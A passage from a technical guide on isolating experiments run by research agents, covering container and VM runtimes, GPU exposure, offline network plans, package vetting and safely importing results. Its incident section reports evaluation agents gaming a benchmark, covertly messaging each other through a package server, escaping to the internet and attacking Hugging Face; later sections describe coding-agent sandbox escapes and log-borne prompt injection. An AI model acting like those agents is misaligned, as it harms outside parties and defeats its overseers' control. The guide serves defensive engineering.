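Sharing a kernel also affects performance. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a memory benchmark that ran one measured program alongside seven others that created load. Programs in ordinary containers slowed down because they all waited for the same locks inside the kernel. Firecracker's virtual machines were not affected by their neighbours once they had started and obtained their memory. An experiment that compares the speed of two algorithms could therefore give a misleading result if another experiment runs in a neighbouring container.

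### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel, written by Google and running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that each container gets two helper programs. One, the Sentry, receives most of the container's system calls and carries them out itself, reimplementing a large part of Linux. The other, the Gofer, handles files. A flaw in the host's kernel is then harder to reach, because the code in the container rarely talks to that kernel directly.

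The operator installs gVisor's runtime, `runsc`, and selects it with one option in the Docker command. The image and other settings stay the same. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that some programs do not work under gVisor because it lacks certain system calls. Wang and Zheng mention build tools as a particular problem, which could affect an experiment that compiles its own packages.

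*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports the overhead for a healthcare company's agents. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence was 20% to 40% slower. The slower reading did not matter there, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the language model. It matters more for training. If a six-minute experiment spends one minute reading images, a 40% increase in reading time adds 24 seconds. An operator can reduce this delay by keeping a small dataset in memory after the first pass.

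### Kata Containers and Firecracker

If code takes control of a virtual machine's kernel (the guest kernel), it still has to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the computer, before it reaches the host. The monitor offers far fewer functions than a full kernel, so there is less to attack.

Kata Containers starts each container in its own lightweight virtual machine, and the operator can keep using ordinary images and most of the same options. Firecracker is a small virtual machine monitor with only a few simulated devices. Amazon uses it to run its customers' code, and Prasakis notes that several hosted sandboxes for AI agents are also built on it. Setting up Firecracker directly takes more work than setting up Kata, because the operator has to supply the guest kernel, the disk and a way to exchange files.

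*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) gives start-up times for all four options. The paper presents a competing product, Edera, but the figures for the others are useful for comparison.

| Option | Full start-up time | Kernel that receives the code's requests | GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s | Host's | Through the host's driver |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | gVisor's, which uses the host's | Through the host's driver, for some cards and driver versions |
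| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | Guest's | Possible if the virtual machine receives the whole card |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | Guest's | Not part of the original design |

The Firecracker figure in *Goldilocks Isolation* is higher than those in other sources mostly because it includes the time to get a container running inside the virtual machine, not only the boot. *Tracekit Box* gives boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives under 200 milliseconds for E2B, a hosted service that uses Firecracker. Even at 2.4 seconds each, starting a hundred experiments takes only four minutes of a ten-hour night, so start-up time is hardly a reason for a research agent to avoid virtual machines.

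How much a container or virtual machine slows a program depends on what the program does. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a study of containers on Arm processors, found that a web server had lower throughput in Kata than in the other runtimes tested at almost all file sizes. A training script should slow down less, because it makes few network requests and mostly does arithmetic, which runs directly on the processor even in a virtual machine.

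Memory needs more planning because a virtual machine has a fixed memory limit, uses some memory for its own kernel, and may not return unused memory to the host. On the example machine, four 14 GB virtual machines can occupy 56 GB even if their scripts use little memory.

A writable folder shared with a virtual machine is as exposed as a bind mount, because the guest can change the folder's contents without escaping the virtual machine. Copying the inputs in and the results out avoids this but uses more disk space.

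### SideKernel on macOS

Containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker Desktop on a Mac runs them all in one Linux virtual machine. The containers share that machine's kernel, which is separate from the Mac's. SideKernel, by Prasakis, separates sessions further by giving each its own small virtual machine, built on Apple's Virtualization framework with a reduced Linux kernel from the Kata project. It was made for Claude Code sessions, not for research agents.

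SideKernel keeps Claude's credentials outside the virtual machine. A small program on the Mac intercepts the agent's requests to the model and adds the credentials, so code in the sandbox normally has no key to steal. A research agent could use the same arrangement.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other sandboxes in 23 tests based on difficulties that people reported in his survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free closed-source product, each passed 19, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru passed 12 each. All five correctly shared a 10 GB file and showed the Mac's user as the owner of files created in the sandbox, so they avoid the ownership problems of Linux containers. However, changes to a file's read, write and execute permissions did not carry over in Microsandbox and SmolVM.

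These results concern features and convenience, not resistance to attack. Prasakis developed SideKernel, chose the tests and ran them himself, and the software has had no formal security review. By default, it gives the agent write access to the current folder, and Prasakis acknowledges that the agent can read, edit or destroy anything in it. Starting SideKernel in a new, empty run folder limits that damage.

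Docker Sandboxes is more mature, but it's also new. The University of Cambridge's *using docker sbx for claude code*, a tutorial for its staff, advises against building team processes on it yet and tells readers to expect to repeat the set-up. Neither product helps much with training on a Mac's GPU, because PyTorch's support for that GPU requires macOS and the sandboxes run Linux.

### Why GPUs weaken the boundary

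In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warned that GPU drivers have a complicated set of functions open to attack and unavoidable low-level access to hardware. They suggested checking and limiting requests to the driver, or modifying open-source drivers, but were not sure how best to address the risk.

A container that uses an NVIDIA GPU also depends on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and the GPU driver. The toolkit makes the card and the driver's libraries available while the container starts, and the driver handles requests during the run. Because the toolkit runs with root privileges on the host, removing capabilities from the container does not protect against a flaw in the toolkit.

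NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its GPU software on Kubernetes list two flaws of this kind from 2025, CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2025-23267, which NVIDIA rated critical and high. An attacker could use a specially prepared image to exploit them and run code or redirect file access through links. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed both, but such flaws are another reason to build the image in advance and not let the model choose one. NVIDIA publishes separate security bulletins for its drivers, so the operator has to keep both the driver and the toolkit up to date.

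gVisor comes close to what Babcock and colleagues proposed. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a program inside the sandbox, `nvproxy`, that passes a script's requests on to the host's NVIDIA driver. It works only with certain driver versions. The April 2025 documentation on pkg.go.dev, an index of software written in Go, lists five supported cards: T4, L4, A100, A10G and H100. These are data-centre cards, so the owner of a workstation with a consumer card should test it before relying on gVisor.

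The developers claim that `nvproxy` adds negligible overhead. It provides less protection than gVisor does for ordinary code, because GPU requests still reach the host's driver. gVisor's design document, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), rules out any separation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and the card provide. gVisor's *TPU Support* likewise warns that isolation from the host's hardware is weaker for Google's accelerators than for ordinary CPU workloads.

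The card itself can also leak information between programs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) cites research on leaks through NVIDIA cards' caches and on weak isolation in Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that splits one card into several. On the example machine, the simplest precaution is to avoid running experiments on the GPU while it is being used for work with confidential data.

Passthrough gives a virtual machine the whole card. The driver then runs in the guest kernel, so a flaw in the driver no longer gives the code control of the host's kernel. *MaLV-OS* (2025) reports that training took 13% longer on average with passthrough, in tests on two machines with one to eight GPUs. Recent models on newer, faster cards slowed down more, partly because virtualisation slows the processor's preparation of the data. If the whole six-minute turn took 13% longer, the example machine would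 complete about 88 experiments in ten hours instead of 100.

Passthrough also means the host can't use the card while the virtual machine runs. The example machine has only one GPU, so its owner would need another way to drive the screen, such as the graphics built into many processors.

### A separate machine

Code that runs on another physical computer, such as an old workstation or a rented server, can't reach the host's kernel, driver or home folder, and it can use a GPU at full speed. AutoResearchClaw's `ssh_remote` mode sends experiments to a remote GPU server. Modal, a hosted service, offers a similar arrangement without a server to maintain, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it for machine learning because of its stronger GPU support.

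The controlling program should log in with an SSH key that works only on the remote machine. SSH agent forwarding has to stay off, because it would let code on the remote machine use the owner's keys to log in to the university's servers. The remote machine should not share a drive with the host, and the operator should reinstall the remote machine from time to time and after any run that looks suspicious.

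Babcock and colleagues advised combining barriers of different kinds, because similar ones tend to have similar weaknesses. They found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked had had critical flaws within the previous two years. Running a container as an ordinary user inside a virtual machine follows this advice and adds little overhead. A flaw in just one of the two does not expose the host, and the container's caps still limit the damage from everyday mistakes.

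For the example machine, a well-configured container is enough to guard against errors in generated code. If experiments install packages that nobody has reviewed, or the model reads text from strangers, a virtual machine or a separate computer is worth the extra work. The table applies if the operator has also set the caps and restricted the mounts described above.

| Source of harm | Boundary without a GPU | Boundary with a GPU |
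|---|---|---|
| Coding errors | Container with an unrelated user ID | The same container with access to the card |
| Shortcuts around a limit | The same container, with the time limit and scoring outside it | The same |
| Hostile packages or documents | gVisor, Kata Containers or Firecracker | Virtual machine with its own card, or a separate machine; gVisor leaves the host's driver exposed |
| A model acting against its instructions | Container inside a virtual machine, or a separate machine | Separate machine with a GPU and no credentials for other systems |

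## Controlling network access and package installation

The container command in the previous section uses `--network none`, which cuts the experiment off from every network. Many experiments can't start this way because they first need to download packages or data. The operator has to allow a connection for that stage and decide what it can reach and which files are present while it is open.

### Why experiments need a connection

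Experiments make most of their network requests during setup. A generated script may import a package that the image lacks, or call a library function that downloads a dataset or a trained network the first time it runs. Some experiments also need a connection later. For example, a study of how language models answer survey questions has to send the questions to a model, usually through a paid API. Other requests are unnecessary, such as when a library checks for a newer version or a tracking tool uploads charts to its website.

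Restricting which files an experiment can open does not stop it from sending out the data it is allowed to read. An experiment on patient records has to read the records, so if it also has an open network connection, it can send them anywhere. The same is true inside a virtual machine. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* lists both the project's files and outbound network access among the things available inside a Docker sandbox, so only the network policy limits where the files can go.

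Network access can also make an experiment's results invalid. *AutoResearchClaw* turns the network off during experiments, partly to stop results from leaking and partly to stop scripts from downloading someone else's results. For example, a script could find a published table of accuracies and report those numbers without measuring anything.

Besides the internet, a container on Docker's default network can usually reach other machines on the local network, such as a storage server, and services on the host that accept outside connections. On a rented cloud machine, it may also reach the provider's metadata service, which can give temporary credentials to programs running there. A rule that blocks only public internet addresses leaves all of these open.

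### Fetch first, then run offline

The usual solution is to split the work into a set-up stage with network access and a run stage with access to private data. Neither stage has both, because code needs both at once to leak the data. This separation is one of the four invariants of AFS, the research agent described earlier.

*AutoResearchClaw* divides the work into three phases. The container has network access in Phase 0, when the system installs packages, and in Phase 1, when it obtains data. Firewall rules inside the container then block the network before Phase 2, when the experiment runs. This policy, `setup_only`, is the default, and the alternatives are `none`, `pip_only` and `full`. Judging by its name, `full` probably keeps the network on throughout, so it is a poor choice for unattended work.

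In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) use two stages on a much larger scale. They wanted to train language models on records of what programs do as they run, so they had a model add tracing statements to four million source files in 14 languages. They then ran the files in Bubblewrap sandboxes, 288 at a time on 12 hosts.

During set-up, a CodeAlchemy sandbox connects through a proxy, a program that makes connections on its behalf. The proxy permits only package registries on an allowlist, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. It also looks up the registries' addresses in advance. This helps prevent leaks, because code can hide data in the names that an ordinary lookup sends to outside servers. Once the packages are installed, the framework ends every set-up process and runs the code in a new network namespace that has no connection.

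| | AutoResearchClaw | CodeAlchemy |
|---|---|---|
| Network during set-up | On for packages and data | Listed package registries only, through a proxy |
| Processes left over from set-up | Can continue in the same container unless the software ends them | None; the framework ends them all |
| What blocks the network during the run | Firewall rules inside the container | A new network namespace without a connection |
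| Who could restore the network during the run | Any process in the container with the capability to administer its network | A process outside the sandbox with administrative rights |

AutoResearchClaw's network rules hold only if the experiment lacks the capability used to set them, because an experiment with that capability can remove the rules with one command. An operator can check by running a harmless script in the experiment's place and having it print the `CapEff` line of `/proc/self/status`, which should contain only zeros. The container also needs the `no-new-privileges` option so that the experiment can't gain the capability later. The `iptables` command covers only IPv4, the older internet addressing system, so a container with an IPv6 address needs a second set of rules.

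CodeAlchemy's sandbox runs code in a new namespace with no network card, so there is no rule for the code to remove. To reach the network, the code would have to join a different namespace or get somebody outside to add a card, and the sandbox drops all the capabilities needed to do either. The design also depends on ending the set-up processes, because one that survived would still be in the old namespace with a route to the proxy, and could pass messages for the experiment through a shared folder.

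An AutoResearchClaw operator can get a similar result by preparing the packages and data in one container, sharing them through a folder, and running the experiment in a second container started with `--network none`. The Docker daemon enforces the restriction from outside the container, and only someone who can send requests to the daemon can change it.

CodeAlchemy also gives some idea of how much software can run offline. Gupta and colleagues ran each file three times and obtained consistent traces from 1.3 million files that use 5,430 libraries. They discarded about 75% of the files because the traces were empty or differed between runs. Some of those files may have failed because they had no connection, but the 75% also includes programs that behave randomly, so it doesn't measure how often offline execution breaks an experiment.

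The sandbox can read most of the host's file system, which would be unsafe on a personal workstation. Empty folders cover `/home` and several other locations, but a second disk with study data would stay readable during set-up, when the proxy is open. Mounting only the folders that set-up needs avoids this.

### Preparing scripts for an offline run

Some libraries contact a server even when the data is already on disk. Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to 1 prevents this in the Hugging Face libraries, which many scripts use to load datasets and trained networks. Setting `WANDB_MODE` to `offline` makes the tracking tool Weights & Biases save its records locally. Without such settings, a script may wait for a connection to time out before it fails or continues, and the model may wrongly attribute the delay to a slow method.

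The controlling program should also tell the model in advance that experiments have no network access, and list the available packages and datasets. Otherwise the model may use up several attempts trying different ways to download the same file.

Packages can be installed once, in an image that every experiment uses. This gives all the experiments the same package versions and avoids nearly all of the repeated installation time. If installation takes 90 seconds, repeating it for a hundred experiments takes two and a half hours of a ten-hour night.

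### Allowlists and proxies

An allowlist enforced by a proxy works only if the sandbox has no other route to the network. Many programs find the proxy through an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but code can ignore the variable and connect directly. The kernel or a firewall outside the sandbox must therefore block every connection except the one to the proxy.

Filtering by domain name gives only coarse control. Docker explains that its sandbox proxy runs on the host and checks the requested domain against the policy, but does not inspect the content. If the policy permits `github.com`, code in the sandbox can reach everything on that site, including material from strangers, and could also send data out through it. Docker adds that domain fronting, which disguises a request as one to a permitted domain, may get past the filter. It advises users to "only allow domains you trust with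 your data".

Package registries need the same scrutiny because they accept uploads as well as downloads. To install from PyPI, a sandbox normally needs only `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, so the allowlist can omit the separate address used for uploads. The npm registry uses one address for uploads and downloads, so a domain filter that permits downloads also permits publishing.

Some proxies decrypt traffic and can refuse uploads. They take more work to maintain, and data can still leak through download requests, which also send text to the server. If the set-up stage contains no private data or keys, a simple domain filter is usually enough because there is little to leak.

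### What happens when a package is installed

Installing a package can run its code before any experiment imports it. Python packages come either as prebuilt wheels, which the installer mostly copies, or as source code, which the installer builds by running instructions from the package. A wheel can also contain a file that makes Python run a line of code every time it starts. With npm, a package can include scripts that run during installation.

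The installer fetches whatever package is requested, and models get package names wrong. In Python, the name in an import statement often differs from the name on PyPI. For example, `cv2` comes from `opencv-python` and `yaml` comes from `PyYAML`. A model that derives the package name from the import may request a different project. Models also sometimes invent plausible names. If nobody has registered an invented name, the installation fails and the model can try again. But an attacker who registers it can supply hostile code to everyone whose model makes the same mistake.

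### Automatic package checks

Checking every package by hand is hardly practical when an agent works through the night. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that designed three psychology studies, analysed data from online participants and wrote the papers. Its analysis agents worked for about eight and a half hours per study and produced about 7,700 lines of code on average. Before installing a package, the system applies the checks below to it and to all its dependencies (the other packages it needs).

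| Check | Example of a package it could stop | Example of a package that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of approved and banned packages | One already known to be hostile | A hostile package that nobody has reported, if the approved list is not strict |
| Similarity to a well-known name | `reqeusts` instead of `requests` | An invented name that resembles no existing package |
| Popularity | A trap that few people have installed | A popular package after an attacker has taken it over |
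| Publisher | One from an unknown account | One from a stolen account |
| Description | One with an empty or unrelated description | One with a convincing false description |
| Release history | One that first appeared yesterday | A hostile update to an old package |

These checks work well against packages registered under misspelled or invented names, because a package created as a trap tends to be new and little used. They are weaker against a malicious release of a widely trusted package. A short waiting period before accepting new releases helps with this, because other users may discover the problem first. The checks can also reject good software that an experiment needs, such as a first-time author's small package for a method published last month.

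Wehr and colleagues install packages in virtual environments, which would not contain a hostile package that passes the checks.

### A fixed local mirror

A stricter option is to let experiments install packages only from a folder that a human operator has filled in advance. Any package name not in the folder produces an error, including misspelled and invented names.

On the example machine, the owner lists the approved packages with exact versions and hashes in a file called `approved.txt`. One command, run with a connection, downloads them:

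```
pip download --only-binary :all: --require-hashes \
  --dest /srv/experiments/packages -r approved.txt
```

The option `--only-binary :all:` restricts `pip` to wheels, so `pip` doesn't build packages or run their code. The hashes ensure that a later download contains the same files. A few packages exist only as source code, and the owner can build those in a disposable container that holds nothing private.

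The experiment's container mounts the folder read-only and installs from it without a network:

```
pip install --no-index --find-links /packages \
  --target /work/packages NAME
```

`--no-index` stops `pip` from looking on PyPI. The packages go into the run folder, so `PYTHONPATH` has to include `/work/packages` for Python to find them.

The disadvantage is the delay when a package is missing. If five of a night's hundred experiments need packages that are not in the folder, those five fail. The controlling program can record the names of the missing packages for the owner to review in the morning. For most projects, the list of required packages should settle quickly, since experiments on one topic tend to use the same libraries.

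A hash check shows only that a file has not changed since the owner approved it, so it does not detect a package that was already malicious at that point. Such a package still runs inside the sandbox, without a network connection.

Organisations often use a package server instead of a folder. The experiment uses it like a local mirror, but the server downloads missing packages on request. This is more convenient, but it gives the sandbox an indirect route to the internet.

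### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used such a server for agents in its research environment. In July 2026, agents in an internal evaluation exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research.

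ExploitGym evaluates whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package server that could reach the internet. OpenAI ran this server so that containers would not have to contact public registries.

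Many workloads also used the same Artifactory login. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity, so agents in separate containers could see traces of each other. The agents began leaving messages on the server, using only the permissions needed to install packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

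Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. In the terms used earlier, the attack began as a shortcut around a limit. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

There were warning signs before the server failed on 4 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were leaving each other notes on the server by mid-May and reached the internet through it on 26 May. A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 5 July, the day after the failure, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access, and it took the server offline. It then removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the weak points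 it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

A day later, agents began using a different flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

The repairs in early July dealt with particular flaws, but the agents could still reach a server with internet access. The containers had "no direct internet access", but that phrase did not cover what they could reach through other services. An operator can find the sandbox's boundary by listing every service it can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, every service along that route is part of the sandbox's defences, and a flaw in one of them can open the sandbox to the internet.

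OpenAI describes several changes since then:

- High-risk workloads may not have internet access, whether direct or through another service, apart from a controlled service that supplies cached pages where a task needs them.
- Untrusted model code has to run in virtual machines.
- The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each enforce their own network limits, and technical controls are meant to stop workloads and services from changing those limits.
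- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such workloads can still reach.
- Automatic monitors examine the models' reasoning and actions and alert staff, who can stop the experiment.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report or examine the planned changes. They also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of their analysis of over a thousand long transcripts, so their counts are better evidence than their account of motives.

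The risk is lower with an ordinary research agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model behind most of the activity as "a highly capable, internal-only research model", and its task was to break into software. According to the technical report, Codex's normal instructions and controls reduced attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of the earlier rate in preliminary experiments. An agent that trains image classifiers will probably never look for a flaw in a package server, though a hostile package might. A folder of files takes less work to run than a server and has no connection to exploit.

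### Model calls without a key in the sandbox

Most research agents don't need to give experiments a model API key, because only the controlling program calls the model. In *AutoResearchClaw*, the stage that runs the experiment makes no model calls. *Docker Sandbox*, the documentation of a small project for running the agent OpenClaw, describes a setup where a gateway process outside the container calls the model, and the container that runs most of the agent's tools can stay offline.

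An experiment that studies a language model can send its requests through a relay, a small program outside the sandbox that adds the API key to each request, as in SideKernel. In Docker's sandboxes, the agent has a placeholder instead of a key, and the proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves. Code that searches the sandbox for credentials finds only the placeholder.

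The key is then safe from theft, but the experiment can still use it through the relay. A faulty loop that makes ten calls a second at one cent each costs 360 dollars an hour. The relay therefore needs a cap on calls or spending for each run, and a list of permitted models. A spending limit with the provider is a good backup in case the relay fails.

The relay also has internet access, so the lesson from Artifactory applies to it. It should forward requests to one fixed address and ignore any other address the experiment supplies. It should not store files or responses that another experiment could read. A relay this simple can be short enough for a person to read in full, unlike a package server.

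Even a relay that works perfectly sends the experiment's questions to the model provider, and those questions could include confidential data such as patient records. For such data, a model on the operator's own machine is safer. Docker shows how to run OpenClaw in a sandbox with a model on the host, without an API key. The example allows the sandbox to contact `localhost`, so an operator who copies it should check whether the sandbox can also reach a notebook server or database on the host. On a workstation with one GPU, the local model also uses graphics memory that the experiment may need.

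### A network plan for the example machine

The owner of the example machine can keep the container from the previous section and give each task its own network rule.

| Task | Network | Files and keys present | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading approved packages | PyPI's two download addresses | The list of packages | The owner, before the project starts |
| Downloading datasets | The sites that host the chosen datasets | No private data or keys | The owner, with a script that a person has read |
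| Ordinary experiment | None | Datasets and packages, read-only; one writable run folder | The system service, as `experiment` |
| Experiment that calls a model | None, apart from a socket to the relay | The same, without confidential data | The system service, as `experiment` |
| Relay | The model provider's address | The model API key | A separate account, `relay` |

The experiment can reach the relay even if its container has no network. The launcher can mount a Unix socket, the kind that the Docker daemon uses, in a container started with `--network none`, so that the experiment can contact the relay and nothing else. A separate socket for each run lets the relay count each experiment's calls. Some client libraries can only connect to a network address, so they need a small forwarding program inside the container.

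The API key belongs in a file that only `relay` can read. The controlling program can also use the relay, through a socket with a higher cap. The key then doesn't have to be in the owner's environment variables, where code running as the host user could find it.

`PrivateNetwork=yes` in the service file, like the service's caps, does not apply to the container, so the Docker command must include `--network none`. The `relay` account, like `experiment`, must not be in the `docker` group.

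Before each run, the launcher can start the same container with a fixed test script in place of the experiment. The script lists the network interfaces in `/sys/class/net`, which should normally contain only `lo`, the container's internal connection to itself. It then tries to look up a domain name, connect to an outside address and connect to the host's address on the local network. If any attempt succeeds, the launcher does not run the experiment. The launcher should also try the same outside connection from the host, because the test would pass if the workstation's internet connection were down.

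When an experiment needs a package or dataset that the plan does not provide, the controlling program records its name and the script that needs it, then moves on to the next experiment. The owner can approve a request by adding the files to the read-only folders. Opening the network for a single run would be quicker, but that run would have access to the datasets and the network at the same time.

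## Bringing results back to the host safely

When the container for run 42 on the example machine stops, its one writable folder holds whatever the script saved. To use these results, the owner opens the files outside the sandbox with an editor, a browser or a Python session. These programs run under the owner's account and can reach the SSH key and the cloud token. If one of them executes code from a file, that code runs on the host without any of the container's limits.

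### Which outputs can carry instructions

A file is plain data if the programs that normally open it only display it or read values from it. A malformed image could still exploit a bug in a viewer, but a notebook or a LaTeX document can run code without any bug, through the ordinary functions of the program that opens it.

| Output | Can it carry instructions? | What could act on them | Safer form to bring back |
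|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics in JSON | No | Nothing in normal use | The same file, with a fixed list of names |
| Metrics in CSV | Sometimes | A spreadsheet program that treats cells as formulas | JSON, or CSV that only a script reads |
| Log | Yes, for some readers | A terminal that obeys control characters; a language model | Plain text without control characters |
| PNG figure | No | Nothing in normal use | The same format |
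| SVG, PDF or HTML figure | Yes | A browser or document viewer | A PNG image made inside the sandbox |
| Model checkpoint | Depends on the format | The library that loads it | A safetensors file |
| Notebook | Yes | Jupyter or an editor, when the owner runs a cell | The code and outputs as text |
| Code repository | Yes | Git, the editor, and build and test tools | Source files as text, without settings or Git data |
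| LaTeX source | Yes | The LaTeX compiler and its build tools | Page images made inside the sandbox |

Some research agents, such as *AutoResearchClaw*, export their papers as LaTeX source, which can be unsafe to compile on the host. The compiler can start other programs if its shell escape option is on. Most installations restrict that option to a few approved programs, but a document can normally still include any text file that the account can read, so a compiled paper could contain part of a private file. The build tool `latexmk` also looks for a settings file in the current folder and runs it as Perl code. Compiling in a container with no network access and no private files avoids these risks.

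Interactive charts are a less obvious risk. Plotting libraries such as Plotly save them as HTML pages, which many coding tools can now preview in a built-in browser. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes tests by the company Forever Security, in which a local HTML file could read the rest of the disk when a user opened it in Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop. The test project looked like a financial report, and one click on its page sent out SSH keys and access tokens. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October 2026. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because the user had chosen to trust the project folder, although Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, a day later.

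### Model checkpoints

PyTorch's usual checkpoint files, which end in `.pt` or `.pth`, contain the network's numbers and a pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle is a list of steps for rebuilding an object. Some steps look up a function by name, and others call it with values from the file. Normally these steps rebuild arrays of numbers, but an attacker can make them call a function that starts a program. The program then runs while the file loads, before the owner has used the model.

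Since version 2.6, PyTorch's `torch.load` has used a restricted reader by default (`weights_only=True`). It accepts arrays, simple values and a short list of approved functions, and stops with an error at anything else. According to the error message, setting `weights_only=False` will probably make the file load but could let it run code. An owner in a hurry or a language model repairing a script may make that change, which is harmless inside the sandbox but removes the protection on the host. The PyTorch version also matters, because a serious flaw in the restricted reader up to version 2.5.1 let a specially crafted file run code even with `weights_only=True`.

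| Format | What loading does |
|---|---|
| `.pt`, `.pth` (PyTorch) | Restricted pickle since version 2.6; full pickle with `weights_only=False` |
| `.npy`, `.npz` (NumPy) | Reads numbers and text; uses pickle only with `allow_pickle=True` |
| `.pkl`, `.joblib` (often used with scikit-learn) | Full pickle |
| `.safetensors` | Reads arrays and short text labels |

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, has no step that calls a function. The first eight bytes give the length *N* of a header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file contains only the numbers. If array *i* has *n*ᵢ elements of *b*ᵢ bytes each, the whole file should have this size in bytes:

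8 + *N* + Σ *n*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

A file storing a network with 25 million four-byte parameters takes up 100 MB plus a small header. A program can check this size without loading the model, and a mismatch shows that the file is damaged or contains something else.

A safetensors file doesn't contain the Python code that defines the network, which the owner also needs. A Hugging Face-style model folder may supply it in Python files next to the checkpoint. The option `trust_remote_code=True` runs those files, so it should stay off on the host. Safetensors also can't store arbitrary Python objects, which some scripts save to resume training. Checkpoints with such objects can stay in the sandbox, where a later run can load them.

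### Files that a host tool runs later

Some dangerous files take effect even if nobody opens them. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven ways their company, Pillar Security, got the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity past their sandboxes. In four of the seven, the agent stayed inside the sandbox and wrote a file in the project folder, where it had permission to write. A program outside the sandbox then trusted the file and ran what it specified.

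| File the agent wrote | Host program that trusted it | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter in a virtual environment | The editor's Python extension, which starts interpreters to identify them | Cursor | Fixed, with a public advisory |
| Git settings in a folder not named `.git` | The editor's Git extension | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Hook settings, which name commands to run at certain events | The product's own hook system | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
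| Task settings for the editor | The editor's task runner | Antigravity | Google accepted the finding but lowered its severity |

The other three cases involved different weaknesses. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent reach the Docker socket, a flaw the vendors have since fixed. Codex approved a Git command by its name without considering its arguments. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. In Antigravity, a macOS sandbox profile allowed every operation except those on a forbidden list, and the list was incomplete. Google judged both Antigravity findings hard to exploit, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google patched neither.

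Pillar sells a product that tracks which files an agent wrote and which programs later read them, so it has an interest in presenting this as the central problem. The fixes and advisories confirm that most of the flaws were real, but they don't show how often attackers use those flaws.

Google argued that a user first has to trust a repository that contains hidden instructions. This is less reassuring for a research agent, because the owner routinely inspects their own run folder and never has to decide whether to trust a stranger's repository. Experiments also normally produce virtual environments and Git repositories, so these don't look suspicious.

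Vendors have fixed particular products, but many ordinary tools still treat files in the current folder as code. The test program `pytest` runs any `conftest.py` it finds. An interactive Python session looks for modules in the current folder first, so if the owner starts Python in a run folder and imports `numpy`, any `numpy.py` there runs instead of the real library. The owner should never open a run folder as a project in an editor, or start Python, Git or a build tool inside one.

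Another hazard is the symbolic link, a small file that points to another path and that most programs follow without notifying the user. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports on GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. A link in a project folder caused the assistant to write to a file outside the folder, while some confirmation prompts showed only the link's harmless name. In the Claude Code test, the model's reasoning identified the link, but the prompt mentioned only an edit to `project settings.json`. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code resolve such links.

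The same trick works in the other direction when results leave a sandbox. A script in the container can create a link called `metrics.json` that points to the owner's SSH key. The key's path doesn't exist inside the container, but if the controlling program opens the link on the host, it reads the real key with the owner's rights and may include it in its next request to the model.

### Logs as input to the model

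Research agents depend on feeding printed output back to the model. That output can include text from strangers, such as a line from a downloaded dataset, a package's error message or an answer from another language model. Cohen and colleagues list logs among the untrusted material that coding agents routinely process, so a prompt injection can also arrive in a log.

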